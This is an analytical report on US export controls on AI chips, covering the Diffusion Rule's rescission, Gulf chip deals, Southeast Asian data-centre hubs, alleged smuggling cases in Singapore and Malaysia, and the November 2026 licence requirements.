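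Saudi Arabia was not included in the July promotion, and its purchases remained far below its plans. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a project with about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, with the larger deployments due to begin in mid-2027. The project's GPU count is less than 5% of the 600,000 chips Humain had talked about a year earlier.

The Gulf lost its best-known advocate in the chip industry when Jensen Huang left Nvidia in November 2026. Winter-Levy told Hancock he expected the company to honour its Gulf contracts but to focus more on compliance and make "fewer splashy announcements". Soliman thought the deals would survive because they were based on agreements between governments.

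## Malaysia, Singapore and the other Southeast Asian data-centre hubs

Before the Diffusion Rule, companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand could buy as many American AI chips as they could afford, whereas the Gulf states had needed licences since 2023. Developers had planned very large data centres in the region on that basis, above all in Malaysia. Washington also had a more specific worry about these countries than about Poland or India, because it suspected that Chinese companies were using them to get American chips, either by smuggling the chips to China or by renting them in local data centres.

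### Why data centres went to Johor

Singapore has little spare land or electricity and paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, so developers looked to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, adds that the region's politics were also an attraction, because its governments professed neutrality and were eager to do business with both Washington and Beijing. A neutral country next to a major business hub was a good place for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips, which they could not legally import.

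Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion (about $300 million) of data-centre investment in 2021, or 0.4% of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion), or 43.9% of the total, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

The customers were both American and Chinese. Microsoft, Oracle and Google had operations or plans in Malaysia, and Chinese companies such as ByteDance were renting GPUs outside China through cloud companies. By November 2026 Malaysia had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and people in the industry told Teoh that about half of it served the Chinese market. That share is a rough estimate because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose who uses them.

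### Malaysia was building more than 50 times what its cap would fill

In January 2025 Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that developers planned to build in Malaysia within a few years, about as much as Meta used to run all its services worldwide at the start of 2024. They thought AI was the only plausible use for so much capacity in one place.

The table compares Malaysia's capacity with the basic cap, assuming that a gigawatt can run 350,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

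| Malaysia | Power | GB200s it could run | Multiple of the basic cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic country cap | 40 to 56 megawatts | 19,750 | 1 |
| Capacity in November 2026 | 1,400 megawatts | 490,000 to 700,000 | 25 to 35 |
| Under construction or planned, January 2025 | 3,000 megawatts | 1.05 to 1.5 million | 53 to 76 |
| Maximum demand of all 117 approved projects, November 2026 | 23,500 megawatts | 8.2 to 11.8 million | 416 to 595 |

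The GPU figures are upper limits, since some of these data centres run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shopping. The last row is especially doubtful. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that operators sign up for far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, even though they may have to pay a penalty for not using it. But even the 3 gigawatts that Patel and colleagues counted site by site far exceeded the cap. They calculated that one cloud company could use up a country's allowance with a single order of 20,000 GB200s, an investment of about $1 billion.

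Malaysia could have turned to companies with validated status, but this would have been awkward. A national validated end user could have filled about 300 megawatts by 2027, so Malaysia would have needed roughly ten of them to fill 3 gigawatts. Each would have had to give BIS a list of its customers, many of whom were Chinese. Under the 7% limit, American and other Tier 1 companies could have filled the 3 gigawatts only if they had about 43 gigawatts of AI capacity between them worldwide. Microsoft's plans would have brought it to the limit in Malaysia, so it could not have taken over sites that local companies were unable to fill. Oracle was already far over its limits and might have had to cut back.

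Local cloud companies did not have to comply until May 2025, but chips shipped after 13 January would count against their allowances. A company that kept buying while it waited for validated status could have exceeded the limit if BIS rejected its application. If the planned computing power had moved to Tier 1 countries or to American hyperscalers, as Patel and colleagues expected, some developers in Johor would have had buildings and power contracts but no chips.

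The rule's restrictions on Chinese customers were aimed at training frontier models, so those customers could have gone on renting chips to run existing ones. Patel and colleagues thought Washington allowed this deliberately, because it could easily cut off Chinese companies that had come to depend on American clouds.

### Nvidia bills Singapore for chips that never arrive there

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, members of the US Congress singled out Singapore in a letter to Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser. They wanted strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. Singapore looked suspicious because it had only about six million people but was Nvidia's largest foreign market by billing address.

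Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, responded in parliament in February that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue and went mainly to large companies and the government, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Figures for 2025 in Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026) show that the gap between billing and use persisted, with 22% of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore but only 1% of the chips in use there.

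The gap is poor evidence of smuggling, because customers who centralise their invoicing in Singapore can have the servers sent directly to a lawful data centre in another country. But it makes smuggling harder to spot, since investigators can learn very little from the invoice about where the chips went.

One percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $1.3 billion, enough to buy some 56,000 H100s at $23,000 each. If deliveries to Singapore were close to Tan's upper limit, the country could therefore have reached its cap in slightly less than a year, though chips for validated companies and small buyers would not have counted towards it.

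### What the server-fraud case proved

On 26 February 2025 Singapore's police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people; prosecutors charged three of them with fraud (Fortune, 2025). The investigation began with an anonymous tip, which the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said had not come from any foreign government.

Prosecutors alleged that, from November 2023 to February 2025, the accused lied to the American companies Dell and Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Asus about who would use their servers. One defendant allegedly posed as an employee of a firm called Luxuriate Your Life and told Super Micro that the firm would keep the servers and lease them out (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). In the larger part of the case, three executives of the Aperia group of companies allegedly claimed that their group would be the end user.

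Police were investigating 22 people and companies in the case, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Prosecutors charged four companies in July 2026. In November they charged a fifth person, the director of a company that had allegedly helped to acquire 917 servers from Aperia. If each server held eight GPUs, as Nvidia's standard AI servers do, they contained about 7,300 chips in total.

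Investigators traced servers from Singapore to Malaysia, but Shanmugam said their final destination was unknown. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so prosecutors had to base the charges on lies to suppliers, which they could prove without showing that any chips had reached China. The authorities thought the servers most likely contained items under US export controls. But at the time, a company could ship such items from Singapore to Malaysia without breaking those controls, as long as the chips stayed with a permitted user.

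The case still gave Washington good evidence that sellers could not rely on what buyers told them. A cap would not have stopped such purchases, since the 7,300 chips were only about 15% of what Singapore could have imported under it. A licence requirement might not have either, unless BIS checked the buyers' answers, because a buyer willing to lie to Dell about the end user would presumably lie on a licence application too.

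### Megaspeed and the rented chips

A potentially much larger case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out the computing power. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that put its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, about 30 times the value of the alleged server fraud that first made headlines. Some of the chips may have gone to China, but Megaspeed denies evading US controls.

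Singapore's police began looking into Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. That June they helped BIS inspect the company's equipment and paperwork on site. The inspection evidently did not settle BIS's doubts, because 17 months later the US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they would help to divert advanced computing hardware. No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

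The case became a political scandal on 8 November 2026, when news outlets reported an alleged affair between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Singapore had investigated her over the servers but not for espionage. It warned her for knowingly giving police inaccurate information and barred her from returning.

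Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had given it little assistance despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro, according to Ng's *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions* (2026). Singapore wanted information from Super Micro to compare with what it had found locally.

Chinese companies could use American chips in Malaysia without smuggling them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The chips were in a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Nvidia allowed such business but required its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese companies to 49% of their services.

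The evidence for remote access is therefore much stronger than the evidence for diversion. If half of Malaysia's capacity served Chinese customers, that was 700 megawatts, though an unknown share of it ran ordinary websites and apps. A strict country cap would have restricted remote access by limiting the number of chips available to rent, but better customs checks would not have affected it because the chips stayed in Johor.

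### Malaysia's permit rule

In July 2025, two months after BIS announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, Malaysia began requiring a permit for high-performance American AI chips leaving the country. The requirement followed allegations of smuggling earlier that year. It also covers chips that only pass through Malaysia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

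The permit gave Malaysian customs a legal basis to stop a shipment. But Malaysia required no licence to import the chips, so officials had no list of imports to compare with exports, and a smuggler who did not apply for a permit could be hard to catch. The rule also had no effect on Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia.

Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, admitted in parliament on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia could not enforce the new American rules without knowing which companies were importing the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He had asked Washington for a list. BIS may not have had a complete one either, since most sales to Malaysia had needed no licence until the month before. The Diffusion Rule would have produced much of that list through licence applications for large orders and signed statements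 for small ones, so the American government would probably have had this information if it had kept the licensing and dropped only the caps.

### The reactions to the November 2026 licence requirement

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer was American. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) said that the five countries presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerated evasion.

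Singapore responded carefully the next morning. Two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to the Americans about "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore were using their chips. He thought the country could manage any loss of transshipment business and was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore. The same day, Josephine Teo, the digital minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access.

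None of the Singaporean ministers attacked the rule. They had some reason for restraint, because Singapore relies on foreign companies' trust to attract business, and the Megaspeed case had damaged that trust. Wong's offer of inspections was also more useful than a protest, because it gave Washington a way to distinguish legitimate buyers from risky ones, which BIS would have to do anyway when reviewing their licence applications.

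Malaysia's position was less consistent. On 10 November Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because nobody had supplied credible evidence or made a formal request. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. After BIS announced the rule, Johari told data centres to comply and said it would give investors "clear direction", though he wanted Washington to clarify how it would treat services to third parties. He had still received no evidence of illegal re-exports, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After Washington blacklisted the Megaspeed companies, his ministry arranged for data centres to be told not to host or serve them.

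Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on 1 December, when he told parliament that Malaysia would accept conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told Trump the same thing in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar described the American condition as a ban on sending chips that American companies make in Malaysia to any country except the United States.

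Anwar's account of the new rule was puzzling, because its main requirements concern chips coming into Malaysia and Chinese companies renting them there. He may have been describing a demand from wider trade talks, since he had also raised the matter with the US trade representative. He defended Chinese chip factories, while his government had already told data centres to follow the rule on Chinese customers. Malaysia had good reason to avoid a dispute, because American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese companies for about RM38 billion.

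Brazil was the only country outside Southeast Asia on the list. The Brazilian developer Scala Data Centers had planned a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" beside a large substation with unused wind and hydroelectric power. An American cloud company could still fill such a site with AI chips without a licence, but a Brazilian one could not.

### Whether the hubs gained from the end of the Diffusion Rule

Malaysia gained from the end of the caps. For 18 months after May 2025, companies there could import as many chips as Nvidia would sell them. Even if only a tenth of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity ran GB200s, those chips would have come to two to four times the basic cap, though chips belonging to validated American companies would not have counted. The end of the caps also freed those companies from the 7% limit. Anwar says Google now has a $15 billion project in Malaysia.

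The investment boom began years before the rule was dropped, so dropping it cannot explain all of the boom. Investment was also already slowing before the scandal broke. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves only about RM28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM48 billion in each of the first two. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns.

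Local companies with Chinese customers have done worst. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, possibly for six months. YTL's power company, which owns its data centres, lost an eighth of its market value within a week. The Shanghai-based former manager who spoke to Mustaffa thought that up to half of the future capacity contracted in Southeast Asia might never materialise. He gave no data for this estimate, but said that some operators had reserved half their capacity for Chinese clients.

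For these companies, the new system is in some ways stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which would have let them buy 1,700 GPUs a year without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies for running models. Now they need a licence for the chips and separate permission to serve a large Chinese customer, unless that customer uses the chips only for recommendations on shopping or social media sites. However, BIS has set no ceiling on what it may approve. Greg Poling of CSIS expects companies in the region to find it increasingly hard to work with both sides until they are "forced to make a decision". EconoTimes describes the rule more narrowly, as a set of tests for particular shipments and uses, which a data centre with a mixed group of customers could probably pass.

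Singapore's gain is less certain. It might have reached its cap within a year or two, so it benefited because it could keep buying. But in January 2025 it was in the same tier as India, Israel and Poland, whose companies can now import chips without a licence, while Singaporean companies need one. If Teo's talks with Kessler produce a workable system of trusted access, that difference will matter little in practice.

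Vietnam gained almost nothing. Its buyers had needed licences since 2023, and BIS still required them after May 2025. The country also lost the promised licence exemption for small orders.

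## Why the Trump administration dropped the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, BIS freed buyers in Malaysia, India and Poland from the rule's caps with a press release of about 300 words. The release did not explain how the administration had reached its decision. Most of the evidence about that decision comes from letters, speeches and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. It suggests that by late April officials meant to change the rule but had not agreed on a replacement, and that they then had to act because the compliance date was close.

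### From the January review to the May announcement

On 20 January, the day he took office, Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *America First Trade Policy* (2025), telling the secretaries of state and commerce to review the whole export control system. They were to advise on changes "in light of developments involving strategic adversaries or geopolitical rivals", according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Announces America First Trade Policy* (2025). *President Trump Issues Sweeping Trade Policy Review Directives to Key Agencies*, by another law firm, Kelley Drye, describes the aim as enforcing and enhancing controls on exports to strategic rivals, and gives 1 April as the general deadline for reports. Neither description suggests that the review was meant to increase chip sales to Poland or India.

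For the next three months, the administration's plans for the rule were unclear. In February, analysts at CSIS still expected Trump to keep the rule and perhaps expand it, and a senior official ruled out exceptions when Netanyahu asked for one. Trump's officials suggested for months that they wanted to make the rule "stronger but simpler", according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). In March, Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, told a conference that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks.

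Seven Republican senators, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, wrote to Lutnick on Friday 11 April and made the letter public the following Monday, as Deccan Herald's *US Republican senators ask Trump administration to reject Biden's AI chip rule* (2025) reported. They asked him to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before 15 May. In the letter, which Senator Roger Wicker's office published in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), they complained that Israel was in Tier 2 and warned that buyers there would turn to China's "unregulated, cheap substitutes". They also wrote, incorrectly, that only Tier 1 countries would have access to American technology. Tier 2 countries could also buy it, within limits that the senators criticized a few lines later.

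By the end of April officials were considering replacing the tiers with worldwide licensing of chip exports and separate agreements with other governments, three sources told Reuters. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, said on 29 April that "some voices" wanted to eliminate the tiers but that it was "still a work in progress". Officials were also considering cutting the exemption for small orders from about 1,700 GPUs to 500.

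This plan could have been stricter than Biden's rule. Without a favoured group of countries, British and Japanese companies might have needed licences until their governments reached agreements with Washington. A small cloud company in Thailand would have lost most of its exemption. Some experts told Reuters that removing the tiers would make the rule more complicated. This is plausible, because officials would have had to replace three sets of terms with dozens.

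Two House Republicans, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick the day after Ross spoke. They asked him to withdraw the rule or make "fundamental changes to its structure", and offered to help design something more targeted (Representative McCormick's office, 2025).

On 7 May Bloomberg reported that the administration planned to rescind the rule, and BIS confirmed it in a statement promising "a much simpler rule". Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) cited a source who said the rescission would come the next day, but it did not. Bloomberg Law's fuller account on 8 May, *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025), described the repeal as not yet final and the debate as continuing, but its sources were sure that the administration would not enforce the rule on 15 May.

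The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally announced the rescission on 13 May in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). GAO later noticed that BIS had published two versions. In a PDF dated 12 May, BIS wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, and on the web page it wrote that it had "announced" one. The PDF's file name begins with "05.07", so BIS may have drafted it on 7 May, the day Bloomberg broke the story.

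Some apparent causes came too late to explain the decision. Brad Smith of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the Senate on 8 May, the day after BIS said it would replace the rule, and DIGITALEUROPE signed its comment on 9 May. If anyone outside the government changed officials' minds, they probably did so by the first week of May.

### Whether the protests kept the rule in doubt

There is good evidence that the objectors at least stopped officials from treating the rule as settled. By May, Axios was calling it a "top target" for the administration and several AI and chip companies. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, described an "increasingly pitched debate" about the rule within the executive branch, Congress and industry since January. If officials had ignored the rule until 15 May, they would have had to start enforcing it, so the objectors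 gained something by keeping it on the agenda.

But Trump's officials would have looked at the rule anyway, because he ordered the review of export controls on his first day, and an unfinished rule from the previous administration's last week was an obvious candidate. Congress was not forcing a decision either. The seven senators were a small minority of the Senate's 53 Republicans, and the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China had supported the framework in January.

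The foundry rule, which the administration kept, offers a rough comparison. The Semiconductor Industry Association criticised its details, but foreign governments did not campaign against it as they did against the tiers, so its survival is what one would expect if protests mattered. But the rule was mainly meant to keep Chinese companies from getting advanced chips made abroad, so one would also expect it to survive if officials wanted to be strict with China and lenient with other countries.

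### Commerce's reasons and the objectors' words

The objectors may have supplied the administration's arguments. The Commerce Department gave its reasons in the statement of 7 May, the press release of 13 May, and remarks by a spokeswoman. She said officials "didn't like the tiered system" and called the rule "unenforceable", according to International Business Times' *US Set To Revise AI Chip Export Rules, Scrapping Tiered System*. The objectors had already made most of these points. Nvidia's description of the rule in the table comes from SiliconANGLE (2025).

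| Commerce Department, May 2025 | Objectors, January to April 2025 |
|---|---|
| "ill-conceived and counterproductive" | "unprecedented and misguided" (Nvidia) |
| "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" | "complex restrictions" and "a cumbersome licensing process" (seven senators) |
| "burdensome new regulatory requirements" | "burdensome constraints on U.S. companies" (seven senators) |
| "stifled American innovation" | "severely curtail U.S. semiconductor innovation" (two House members) |
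| "unenforceable" | "even harder for the Federal government to enforce" (seven senators) |
| "second-tier status" for dozens of countries | "the second basket" (President Duda of Poland) |

Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and export controls, wrote that BIS had "aligned with industry criticisms". That seems fair, but most of the similarities between BIS's wording and the industry's are weak evidence that companies influenced the decision. Republican officials call many regulations burdensome, and would have used the word here without Nvidia's influence.

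The complaint about second-tier status is more distinctive, because it came mainly from foreign governments. Commerce probably did take this argument from the objectors, but it is harder to believe that it weighed heavily with officials who were about to upset the same governments over trade. That spring, Trump's administration was planning a 31% tariff on Switzerland, one of the countries it now said Biden had insulted.

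The two House members seem to have had Nvidia's help in making their case to Lutnick. They called the regulation "B.I.S. Rule 00636", an unusual name that is close to the one in Nvidia's lobbying report for the first quarter. They also warned about "mainstream compute technologies", much as Nvidia's Ned Finkle had warned in January about mainstream computing. Anyone could have found the number in the Federal Register, so this evidence is only suggestive. But if Nvidia did brief them, Lutnick was hearing one company's argument from several sources.

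In its press release, BIS left out the objectors' most common argument, that countries under a cap would buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and both groups in Congress had all made it. Yet in the same release BIS announced guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, and a month later its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress how few of them Huawei could make. Kessler may have left the argument out because he did not believe it, at least for 2025.

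BIS also did not mention the complaint that nobody had been consulted. Raising it would have been awkward, because BIS was dropping the rule while its own comment period was still open.

The objectors therefore supplied much of the public case for dropping the rule, but that does not show that their arguments persuaded anyone. An agency that has already decided for other reasons will still look for respectable arguments, and many were available by May.

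### Requests the administration turned down

The outcome mostly differed from what the objectors had asked for, which suggests that they did not decide it. Microsoft had wanted BIS to drop the caps but keep the security standards, and BIS stopped enforcing both. Anthropic had asked the government not to pause the rule. Oracle had wanted the government to start again with a public proposal, and the senators had wanted an alternative by 15 May, but BIS only promised a replacement "in the future".

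Poland never got the Tier 1 place it had asked for. Once the Trump administration dropped the tiers, this no longer mattered to Polish chip buyers, but it still mattered to the Polish government because no American official had said that Poland belonged in the same group as Germany.

The allies' protests also don't explain why the administration repealed the rule rather than amending it. BIS could have satisfied Poland and Israel by adding them to the list of exempt countries. It could have added the whole European Union and still kept the caps for the Gulf and Southeast Asia, though any such list would have left some countries out.

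Nvidia came closest to getting what it wanted. Bloomberg reported that the company had pushed for wholesale repeal, and after the news broke, Nvidia thanked the administration for its "leadership" and promised jobs and a smaller trade deficit. Senior White House officials agreed with Nvidia about sales to third countries, but not about sales to China. The government had restricted Nvidia's H20 chip there in April, and in the week of the repeal Jensen Huang was still arguing, without success, for access to a Chinese market he expected to be worth $50 billion within a couple of years.

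### Dislike of Biden's rule and the views of David Sacks

Trump's officials had an obvious political reason to repeal a Biden rule, which must have made repeal more attractive. BIS named the Biden administration four times in its short press release, and Kessler accused it of trying to impose its AI policies "on the American people". But the political motive cannot have been enough on its own, because the same officials kept Biden's controls on China and his foundry rule, and toughened the restrictions on the H20. On 8 May they had not yet decided what to do about the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights.

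The opinions of particular officials better explain the decision. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "to win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go", according to *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says* (Klimasinska, 2025). On 13 May he told an investment forum in Riyadh that the rule had "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world", Reuters reported. He said the United States could manage the national security risks without blocking the spread of its chips. In July he accused Biden of having hurt the Gulf's AI ambitions, according to *Do we have to alienate everybody?* (Combs, 2025), whose title quotes Sacks.

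Sacks was consistent and had access to the president, and his view was close to the one Huang had put to reporters on 30 April. But Sacks made all these statements after BIS had said it would replace the rule. They show that he agreed with the decision, but not whether he made it, or whether Nvidia had persuaded him or he was already convinced.

Others in the administration disagreed with Sacks. The Carnegie Endowment wrote on 8 May that there were "multiple competing factions". At the end of April, officials were still discussing a plan for worldwide licences, which differed greatly from Sacks's idea of letting American technology spread. In Riyadh, he said that diffusion was not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia, according to Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners*, but BIS continued to require Saudi buyers to get a licence for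 every advanced chip.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

Lutnick's remark in March suggests another motive. A source told Reuters that agreements with individual governments would fit Trump's trade strategy and make it easier to use chips as leverage in other negotiations. A fixed cap weakens that leverage, because a country that already knows how many chips it can have has less reason to make concessions to get them.

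Biden's rule had also allowed limited bargaining, on terms that had some connection to the chips. Governments could double their caps by aligning their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the scheme that Reuters described, a US official could have asked for unrelated concessions, such as lower tariffs or an investment in Ohio, and offered far more chips in return.

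The wish for leverage explains the April plan much better than it explains BIS's decision in May to stop enforcing the caps. That decision let India, Israel and Poland buy as many chips as they could pay for, and Washington got nothing in return for giving up its means of pressure. A negotiator who wanted leverage over 150 countries would have kept the caps and offered to lift them one by one. The threat of a replacement rule may have preserved a little of that pressure, but buyers could respond to a vague threat by ordering early.

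The Gulf states were the exception. Their buyers still needed licences after the Diffusion Rule ended, so Washington could approve a deal of any size or refuse it, which was nearly ideal for bargaining. Bloomberg expected the replacement to focus on direct negotiations with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

### The Gulf tour and the compliance date

Many Tier 2 governments were "furious" about the rule, especially the Gulf powers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The head of G42, however, had shown no anger in public. Axios reported on 7 May that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were "lobbying hard" to loosen their restrictions before the deadline. Semafor put the investments they were offering at $2 trillion. Bloomberg wrote that the Emirati pledge of $1.4 trillion had "bent the conversation in the country's favor" and that Trump had already expressed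 interest in easing the restrictions on the Emirates.

The size of the caps and the timing of the rule both support this explanation. Even a doubled cap would have covered less than five months of G42's reported share of the deal that Trump discussed on his tour, and validated status would have covered little more than a year. The Commerce Department was due to begin enforcing the rule in the same week that Trump celebrated a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the rule would have made impossible.

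Trump avoided an argument over exceptions by dropping the caps for every country. If he had exempted only the Emirates, he would have had to explain to Netanyahu why they deserved an exception that Israel had been refused in February. Poland and India would have asked the same question.

The timing of Trump's Gulf tour is weaker evidence than it seems that the tour led his administration to drop the rule. Trump was in the Gulf from 13 to 16 May, and companies were due to start complying on 15 May, a date Biden's officials had set in January. Even without the tour, BIS would have had to enforce, postpone or abandon the rule that week. Because it had no replacement ready, it would probably have postponed or abandoned it.

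The deadline best explains when BIS acted, and the Gulf deals are the strongest reason it could not let the caps begin. Neither explains why some officials already wanted to scrap the tiers in April. Opinion inside the administration was probably the main reason for that, and companies such as Nvidia had their best chance of influence by shaping that opinion. The allies' complaints look more like a welcome supporting argument for dropping the rule than a cause of the decision.

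This is an inference that new documents could overturn. It is not publicly known who made the final decision, whether officials considered postponing the compliance date instead, or whether the Gulf states asked for a general repeal or only for better terms for themselves. Neither BIS's press release nor Bloomberg's account mentions what the January review concluded. Nvidia's lobbying reports list the agencies it contacted but do not describe the discussions.

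These gaps exist partly because BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule with only a press release, after using 41 pages of the Federal Register to issue and explain it. When Commerce later defended this to GAO, it stressed the benefit to industry, and GAO's account of its reply does not mention the offended allies. But GAO was asking a legal question about the effect on companies, so Commerce had little reason to bring up diplomacy.

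### The case for amending the rule

On 8 May, the day after BIS's first statement, Carnegie published the fullest argument for keeping some version of the tiers. Carnegie accepted that Biden's officials had made several mistakes and proposed correcting them one at a time.

Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the entire EU, including Poland and Portugal, could join the favoured group. Carnegie thought these countries posed little risk of smuggling and that excluding them did serious diplomatic harm. Other governments could earn promotion, which BIS had never mentioned as a possibility. India would get a larger allowance. The big American cloud companies would still have to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States, but BIS would drop the 7% limit on the share they could place in any one Tier 2 country. Carnegie thought that limit did little for security.

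Carnegie, like Anthropic, wanted to cut the exemption for small orders. It proposed lowering the limit from 1,700 GPUs to about 300, then doubling it every year for three years to keep pace with better chips. By the third year the limit would have reached 2,400, more than the 1,700 Carnegie was criticising, although each newer chip would have used up more of it.

These changes would have given Poland and Israel most of what they wanted, and Microsoft a good part. They would not have satisfied Nvidia, which opposed the whole system, or given the Emirates anything close to 500,000 chips a year. Amending the rule would therefore have done more to resolve the complaint Commerce chose to emphasise, about relations with friendly countries, than to satisfy the interests that seem to have mattered more.

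Carnegie also saw problems with the alternatives. If the United States tried to monopolise AI chips, it would lose foreign markets, and Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls against China. If it negotiated with every country separately, it would have too few officials to handle dozens of talks and thousands of licensing decisions. Biden's officials had needed months to help broker the deal between Microsoft and G42, and never reached a wider agreement with the Emirates.

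Carnegie thought that returning to the 2023 controls, with some additions for smuggling hotspots, was a reasonable short-term response. It expected smugglers to move on, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America, which would force Washington to keep adding countries. This forecast was fairly accurate: Bloomberg's sources already expected new curbs on Malaysia and Thailand, and when BIS imposed them in November 2026, it also included Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. The warning about too few officials also held up reasonably well, since G42 waited six months after the Gulf tour for its first approval.

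### Critics of the withdrawal

Three days after the announcement, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, criticised the decision in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025). It argued that the withdrawal would probably let China exploit existing gaps in the controls and that the administration had offered no clear alternative. But it also thought the rule was so rigid that it would have held back AI development in allied countries.

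To partly address the gaps, BIS issued guidance with the announcement on how to spot diversion and on the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models. Jenner & Block considered it largely a restatement of existing policy. The guidance could help honest exporters recognise suspicious customers, but it was no substitute for a licence requirement.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, worried instead that generous foreign subsidies could draw the most advanced AI training, and the jobs with it, out of the United States. In a letter on 31 July, summarised in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025), they asked Lutnick and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to reinstate the parts of the rule that discouraged American companies from building data centres abroad. They were defending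 the percentage limits, which Oracle had found very restrictive, more than the country caps. They also conceded that critics had "rightfully" called the rule too complicated and burdensome.

Some of the rule's opponents also wanted a replacement. Senator Pete Ricketts welcomed the decision on 7 May but said he looked forward to working on a new rule (Senator Ricketts's office, *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration's Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In July Mark Alford, a Republican congressman from Missouri, wrote to Lutnick that Biden's rule would have helped China win the AI race. He also urged Lutnick to replace it quickly so that American companies would have "a stable environment" to compete in (Representative Alford's office, 2025).

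## Two later licensing plans and the objections they met

Senator Ricketts and Representative Alford asked for a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in 2025, but BIS did not have a full draft until February 2026. The draft, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", would have required licences for chips going to almost every country. BIS sent it to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March. In November 2026, BIS issued a different rule, which took effect and was aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. This rule added five countries to the licence requirements and exempted American companies there, so it had far fewer powerful opponents.

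### A licence for nearly every foreign sale

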